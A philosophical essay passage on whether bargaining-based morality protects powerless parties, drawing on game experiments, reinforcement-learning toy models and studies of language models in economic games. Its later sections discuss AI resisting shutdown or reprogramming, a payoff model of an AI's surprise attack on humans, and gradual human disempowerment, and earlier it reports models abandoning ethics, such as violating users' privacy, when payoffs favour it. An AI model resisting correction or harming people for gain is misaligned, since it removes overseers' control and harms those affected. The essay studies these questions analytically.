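These results make it more believable that a practice of protecting the powerless could last. But they help the contractarian less than they seem to, because the practice would rest partly on a motive that Gauthier's bargainers do not have.

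The bystander, who had 50 points, may also have punished out of envy that the dictator finished with more, rather than out of sympathy for the recipient. But envy cannot explain all such punishment. When Fehr and Fischbacher had bystanders watch a prisoner's dilemma, 5 of the 24 bystanders punished players who had both refused to cooperate, although those players already had less than the bystanders.

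Gauthier's translucent but selfish people could overlook a man who robbed only the helpless. Real bystanders seem less willing to do so. About 60 per cent punished a stingy dictator, whose partner had no way to respond, while 46 per cent punished a player who exploited a willing cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma experiment. The payoffs differed, so we can't tell from these figures which offence people thought worse, but bystanders did not punish only those who cheated useful partners.

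Punishing a dictator doesn't help the recipient she left with nothing. When researchers later let bystanders spend their money on compensating the recipient as well, about 40 per cent both punished and compensated, 32 per cent only compensated and 6 per cent only punished. This result is more encouraging for someone like Clara, who needs care more than revenge.

### Language models

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, had versions of ChatGPT play several of the same games, including the dictator and ultimatum games. Where the chatbots differed from typical people, they tended to be more altruistic and cooperative. The researchers estimate that the chatbots behaved as if maximising an average of their own payoff and their partner's. A player who did this would have no reason to treat a partner worse for being powerless.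 But these chatbots are several generations old, and newer models may behave differently.

The chatbots also lost nothing by dividing an imaginary hundred dollars, whereas a student who hands over ten francs goes home with ten francs less. The chatbots' answers may show only what they have learned to describe as a decent division.

The same caution applies to work on animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025), by Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, tested whether language models discriminate by species. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. They often justified harming farmed animals but refused to justify harming other animals. This resembles the difference between the dog and the chicken under Cohen's secondary standing. A model could learn the pattern from human writing without weighing anyone's power, and its answer to a question about chickens has no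 consequences for it.

A direct test would change only what the partner can do. Suppose a model has 100 minutes of computing time to divide between its own task and another agent's, and it receives a score for its own task. In one version the other agent can veto the division and cancel both tasks. In a second, a veto removes only a tenth of each agent's time, and in a third the other agent has no veto. The experimenter should avoid the names of the famous games, because the model has probably read how people are supposed to play them. The possible results would mean different things:

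| What the other agent can do | If the model responds only to power | If it follows a fixed rule of fairness | If it behaves like Handgraaf's participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel both tasks | Gives a large share | Gives half | Gives a large share |
| Remove a tenth of each agent's time | Gives a small share | Gives half | Gives a smaller share |
| Nothing | Gives nothing | Gives half | Gives more than to a partner with a little power |

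The experimenter could then repeat all three versions without a score, asking the model only which division would be right. If it recommended an equal split but kept most of the computing time for itself when its score was at stake, its moral judgments would poorly predict its conduct. The experimenter could also vary what the other agent could achieve without an agreement. *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions* (Lois and Riedl, 2022) separates the power to decide from having an attractive alternative in experiments with people. An agent with no veto but plenty of its own computing time is powerless in the game but not in need. If the model gave this agent less than it gave a needy partner, it would not be basing its division on power.

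## What would AI agents trained on game payoffs learn about powerless parties?

An AI agent that learned only from its own payoffs could learn restraint toward players who can reward or punish it, but nothing in its training would teach it restraint toward anyone else. Gauthier's bargainers reach a similar result by reasoning about their interests, while a learning agent can reach it by trial and error, without any idea of a bargain. Current language models are a more complicated case because they learn from human writing before they play any game for points.

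### How an agent learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards. In self-play, it practises against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve along with it. Programs have learned to play chess and Go extremely well this way.

One simple method keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and moves it a little toward each new reward:

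new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose an agent farms a plot beside a river. Each round's harvest is worth 6 but leaves waste. The agent can cart the waste away, which reduces its reward to 5, or dump it in the river and keep all 6. Each dumped load leaves a woman downstream worse off by 5. If the agent's reward estimates for both actions start at 0, trying each action once raises the estimate for dumping to 0.6 and the estimate for carting to 0.5. After many rounds the estimates settle near 6 and 5, and the agent dumps its waste almost every time.

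The woman's loss appears nowhere in the formula, so the estimates would be the same if she lost 500 instead of 5. Giving the agent a camera pointed at her ruined crops would not help, because no reward depends on what the camera shows. More advanced methods replace the list of estimates with a neural network, but they still adjust it to increase the agent's own reward.

### Two harvesters and a woman downstream

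The game now has a second harvester with its own plot and waste. In each round, either harvester can also steal from the other, in which case the thief gains 2 and the victim loses 3. If both steal, each loses 1. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.9.

If one harvester answers any theft by stealing in every later round, a partner who steals gains 2 at once but can then expect nine more rounds in which each loses 1. Stealing therefore leaves the partner 7 worse off, and a partner that plays enough games can learn to stop. But two agents that both begin by stealing may continue, because whichever stops first loses 3 a round instead of 1, even though each would gain if both stopped.

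The harvesters have nothing to gain from restraint toward the woman, because she can do nothing that changes either one's reward. Over an average game of ten rounds, each harvester saves 10 by dumping and she loses 100. The harvesters could become perfectly honest with each other and still go on dumping.

The result changes if others react to how she is treated. If the second harvester fines the first an amount *f* for dumping, and does so with probability *q*, the first learns to cart its waste away when:

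*qf* > 1

A fine of 3 in two rounds out of five would be enough, because the expected loss is 1.2 per round. But the second harvester also learns from its own rewards. If imposing a fine lowers its reward by 0.5 and brings nothing back, it will learn to stop.

Practices like those in Vanderschraaf's and Sugden's models can last once everyone follows them, but agents that begin with random behaviour would first have to arrive at one by chance. An agent that spares the woman early in training immediately gets a lower payoff, when nobody yet punishes dumping, so training will probably remove the behaviour before the practice can form.

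She might still benefit by accident. If each load of dumped waste also lowered the other harvester's payoff by 2, both harvesters would gain by stopping, and the water would reach her clean. Designers could also choose to make her losses count, either by adding her payoff to the harvesters' rewards or by scoring one shared policy on its average result across randomly assigned roles.

### Indifference and hostility

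The harvesters do not learn to dislike the woman. Suppose an agent has four ways to deal with its waste:

| What the agent does | Its reward | Effect on the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the waste as fertiliser | 7 | 0 |
| Dumps it | 6 | −5 |
| Carts it away | 5 | 0 |
| Turns it into poison and pours that into the river | 3 | −20 |

The agent learns to sell its waste as fertiliser, which protects the powerless person whom dumping would harm. If the fertiliser market closes, the agent goes back to dumping. It does not settle on making poison, because that is expensive and harming her more brings it nothing. A hostile agent would accept a lower reward to harm her.

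An indifferent agent is less dangerous than a hostile one in this respect, but there is no limit to the harm it will do for a small gain. Even if dumping saved only 0.01, an agent that had fully learned the game would still dump, however much that harmed her.

Rewards may not determine everything an agent learns. Early in training, a neural network that has learned not to steal from its partner could well treat the woman like a partner too, especially if the two look alike in its data. But each load of waste the agent carts away for her sake lowers its payoff by 1, so further training favours any change that helps it tell her apart from someone who can retaliate. The same problem weakens Eriksson's evolutionary explanation of human sharing.

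### Danielson's reciprocators

Philosophers studied artificial players of this kind well before modern reinforcement learning. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson built programs to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and his "moral robots" did better than amoral competitors. Philipps writes in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994) that the programs could recognise one another's strategies before moving, and that successful strategies spread by a process like natural selection.

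Danielson's most successful strategy, the "reciprocal cooperator", cooperates only with players whose own cooperation depends on getting cooperation in return. Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximizer, it exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Philipps likens Gauthier's agent to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and Danielson's to one who offers a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

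Suppose each player meets one reciprocal cooperator, one unconditional cooperator and one straightforward maximizer, with the payoffs from the soldiers' dilemma. A constrained maximizer earns 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 5. A reciprocal cooperator earns 2, 3 and 1, for a total of 6. The extra unit comes from the unconditional cooperator, who would never retaliate. Danielson (2002) later reported in *Competition among cooperators* that reciprocal cooperators exploit more tolerant cooperators and supplant constrained maximizers.

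Gauthier replied that Danielson had created a "moral monster". Danielson defended it by looking at the whole population. Constrained maximizers help unconditional cooperators survive, which gives straightforward maximizers someone to prey on. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both the unconditional cooperators and those who prey on them. Philipps likens this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He thinks the argument loses its appeal when applied to real people, as in a proposal to remove asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis will have nobody to attack.

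The unconditional cooperators produce something their partners want, and they suffer because they never withhold it, like Hume's creatures who must obey every order. Their powerlessness differs from that of the woman downstream, who loses only because she is in the way.

Philipps finds the game of Chicken more troubling than the prisoner's dilemma. Two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses face, but both die if neither swerves. Players do well by giving way to tough opponents and standing firm against soft ones, so an agent trained on this game would learn to bully anyone who always swerved.

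### Learning from other agents' punishments

Later researchers let agents learn from being punished by others, and such punishment is also what gives people in Vanderschraaf's model a reason to help. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had agents play a game of gathering berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting the illness with the berry. They did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo, because other agents punished the eater and the punishment was easier to connect with the act.

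The researchers then added a second taboo against a harmless berry. This "silly rule" made agents faster and more reliable at learning both to punish and to comply, and it improved results in the middle stages of training.

Agents that can learn to enforce a pointless rule about berries could presumably also learn to enforce a rule against dumping, or to punish anyone who gave the woman food. Boyd and Richerson's work would suggest that learning by punishment does not favour the norms that protect her. The taboo on poisonous berries also had an advantage that a rule against dumping lacks, because it benefited the agents who obeyed it.

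In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent could observe every punishment in its group. Part of the agent learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and the agent was also motivated to punish whatever the group punished. Social norms emerged among these agents. A newcomer to a group that already punished dumping might therefore learn the rule and help enforce it, even without any material gain from doing so.

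But the designers supplied the motivation to join in, which has the same role in this system as real bystanders' willingness to fine a stingy dictator. Once agents have that motivation, a protective norm becomes easier to sustain, but someone still has to start it.

### Why language models start from somewhere else

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, including laws against cruelty, stories about people who rescue strangers, and arguments about what the strong owe the weak. Developers then train it further, partly on human judgments about which answers are better. So before anyone trains it on game payoffs, it already has tendencies, some of which favour the powerless.

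These tendencies differ between models. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues tested models on standard economic games in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026). GPT-4o cooperated more than its payoffs warranted and responded little when the incentives changed. The reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. The comparison shows that learning from human text does not determine how a model will play. But two models, both since replaced by newer ones, are too few to show that better reasoning makes a model more selfish.

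Models can also abandon good behavior when it lowers their payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. It added situations where the most profitable move was unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. Models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so reduced their payoff. Results varied sharply between models, and more capable ones were not generally more ethical.

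The privacy cases are closest to the river example because the users whose data is at stake are not players and cannot retaliate in the game. In the contract cases, the partner can retaliate. Comparing the two with the same payoffs would show whether models abandon their principles more readily when the victim cannot retaliate.

### Training models with moral rewards

Researchers have also tried to strengthen moral behaviour by changing the reward. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant and colleagues gave simple learning agents reward functions based on consequences, norms or virtues, and studied when agents with different rewards cooperated, defected or exploited one another. They then applied the idea to language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using one reward based on the model's actions and another based on the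 consequences.

Neither kind of reward automatically protects an outsider. If a consequence-based reward adds up only the two harvesters' payoffs, dumping still scores 1 more than carting. If it also includes the woman downstream, dumping scores 4 less. A reward based on actions might penalise an agent for cheating someone who has just cooperated, but she never gets a turn to cooperate. In both cases the designer has to decide that she counts before the agent can learn to treat her well.

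In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples instead of rewards. They calculated how two kinds of player would act in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, and trained the model to imitate each. One kind is purely self-interested. The other, which behavioural economists call *homo moralis*, gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as she does. They wanted to find out whether small datasets could produce distinct kinds of behaviour.

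A harvester of the second kind would ask what would happen if every harvester dumped its waste. If the waste harms only people downstream, every harvester would save 1. This question protects the woman only if the harvester also asks what it would want if it could have been in her place.

Lessons from a game also may not carry over far to other situations. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that Tennant and colleagues tested their language model on games too similar to the one they had trained it on to prove that it had learned a general moral disposition. Training a model to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma might teach it little about how to treat someone outside the game.

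*Pedagogical Games* provides some evidence against this objection. A language model trained with moral rewards on games that consisted entirely of numbers, with no moral language, later took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. However, this happened only when the training used repeated public goods games whose difficulty matched the model's ability. Pairwise games of reciprocity did not have the same effect.

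One possible explanation is that players in a pairwise game learn to deal with a partner who can repay them, while contributors to a public fund also benefit people who may give them nothing. The experiment does not establish this. A fall in harmful actions also does not show whether the model treats the helpless as well as it treats those who can respond. But if the explanation is right, games built around reciprocity are a poor way to teach a model to care about anyone outside the exchange.

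### When people are the weaker party

If AI systems became much more capable than people, humans in general might become the powerless party that AI agents could ignore. Some writers have tried to find ways to protect them by making peace benefit both humans and AI systems.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future systems that can do most economically valuable work, reason strategically and pursue goals that people do not share. Under current law, these systems would be their developers' property. If a system's goals matched its developer's by only 40 per cent, the developer would have reason to shut it down or reprogram it to get one that matched by 80 per cent. The system would have reason to resist, because it could not achieve its goals once shut down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each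 does best by disabling the other first.

They consider two simpler solutions before proposing their own. Threatening to punish a dangerous system would add little, since it already expects its owner to switch it off. A right not to be shut down arbitrarily would not be enough either, because people could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable. Such a right also benefits one side only at the other's expense.

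Their solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the destroyed side could not sue. But billions of small trades would give each side a growing reason to preserve the other. An AI system with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

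The soldiers' payoffs can illustrate the argument, with 2 for mutual peace, 3 for a successful surprise attack, 1 for mutual attack and 0 for the victim of a surprise attack. Now suppose that peace on both sides also allows future trade worth *T* to the AI system. If it thinks people will keep the peace with probability *p*, peace is the better choice when:

*p*(2 + *T*) > 3*p* + (1 − *p*)

This simplifies to *pT* > 1.

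| Value of future trade to the AI system | Payoff from mutual peace | Payoff from a surprise attack | Probability of human peace needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | No probability is high enough |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | More than 1/2 |
| 10 | 12 | 3 | More than 1/10 |

Trade makes peace worthwhile without requiring the system to care about people. It doesn't make peace certain, because if the system were sure people would attack, it would still do better to attack too. And the value of a surprise attack would not stay at 3 if the system became strong enough to win easily.

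Salib and Goldstein define the AI systems they discuss by what the systems can do, without assuming that they are conscious. Their argument would therefore support rights for a machine that felt nothing, if it were useful and dangerous enough, but not for a hen that suffers. *AI Rights for Human Safety* says in an earlier abstract that giving AI systems only the right not to be needlessly harmed, as people have given some animals, would do little to prevent conflict. If power shifted far enough toward AI systems, people with nothing to offer them would have to rely on the same kind of right, and the systems' promise to respect it would be no more credible than the human promise that Salib and Goldstein reject.

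### What happens if human work loses its value?

Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful trading partners for longer than many others think, even if AI systems become better at every task. They base this on comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 designs or carry out 50 inspections, while a person can produce 1 design or carry out 2 inspections. For each inspection, the system gives up 2 designs and the person gives up only half a design. If the system gives her 2 designs for an hour of inspections, she gets twice as many as she could have produced herself. The system hands over 2 designs instead of losing 4 by doing the inspections itself, so both gain.

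The argument shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. The system would never give the person more than 4 designs for an hour of work. If the land and energy that keep her alive for an hour could run enough machines to produce 10 designs, she could not outbid the system for them. A system strong enough to take her land would gain more by taking it than by employing her. She would then be like Eriksson's contributor who adds something to the surplus but needs more than she adds. Comparative advantage also matters less if AI systems need few resources to make more copies of themselves to do the inspections.

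People might lose their bargaining power without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that small advances in AI could erode human influence over the main systems of society, even without openly hostile AI systems or any single breakthrough. Employers and governments now have reason to consider people's interests because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That reason would weaken if AI systems did the work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose economically viable jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that society would have to manage how it adopts AI and make sure people's needs were met.

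*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Because the loss would take time, people who saw their wages falling could still vote, strike or restrict the use of AI, and might interrupt the process before they became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can avoid this outcome, but only with substantial effort, including international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

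People could also live on what they own instead of what they earn. A woman who owns land can rent it to an AI company after her labour has lost its value, but her property protects her only while those able to seize it have a reason not to. AI systems that own property would have their own reasons to support courts that enforce such claims. But they could keep the courts for disputes among themselves and stop enforcing people's claims, just as Sugden's workers could collect only for those able to pay.

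The same problem affects more optimistic proposals to derive good behaviour from cooperation. *Morality as Cooperation Part II* suggests that agents with selfish goals could gradually improve their moral codes until they reached a stable arrangement in which people and AI systems cooperated peacefully. It defines cooperation as action that benefits agents within the group, such as trade. Such an arrangement could include people while they had something to trade, but if they no longer did, the agents could improve their own payoffs by adopting a code that left people out.

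### Could an imagined agreement replace the bargain?

Some researchers want AI systems to follow the terms of a fair agreement, even if actual bargaining power would produce different terms. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Levine and colleagues, proposes aligning AI with principles that people with different values would endorse after fair deliberation. They argue that this prevents one party from imposing its views on the others.

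An AI system cannot work out what everybody would agree to each time it makes a decision, so the researchers suggest approximations that balance accuracy against computing resources. A system managing the river might follow a rule against dumping in ordinary cases, and compare everyone's interests more fully only during a flood or a drought. In a fair deliberation, the woman downstream would be unlikely to accept a loss of 5 so that a harvester could save 1. She might accept some dumping in return for compensation, but the harvesters would still have to take her interests into account.

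A mutual-advantage contractarian will ask why an AI system should honour an agreement that brings it no benefit. It would do so because its developers had trained it to. Gauthier had to persuade a sceptic who already had his own aims, whereas developers partly determine what an AI system aims at. This makes the contractualist proposal more practical for machines than as an answer to that sceptic. But the proposal depends on the training working, and Salib and Goldstein assume that nobody yet knows how to ensure that advanced systems have the goals people want. If they are right, legal rights and trade might still restrain a system that had not learned to care about fair agreement, as long as people had something to offer it.

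The proposal also faces the difficulties that Rawls's defenders had with people like Clara. Someone has to decide who takes part in the imagined deliberation, and a system that considered only those able to deliberate would leave her out along with animals. Approximating the deliberation could make this worse. A system might predict a farmer's views from thousands of written complaints by other farmers, but Clara has written nothing and her carers may disagree about what she wants. A shortcut that considers only the people whose views are easiest to predict would exclude her. Designers could require the system to spend more effort on those who can't speak for themselves, but a developer interested only in profit would pay for this only if customers or regulators insisted.
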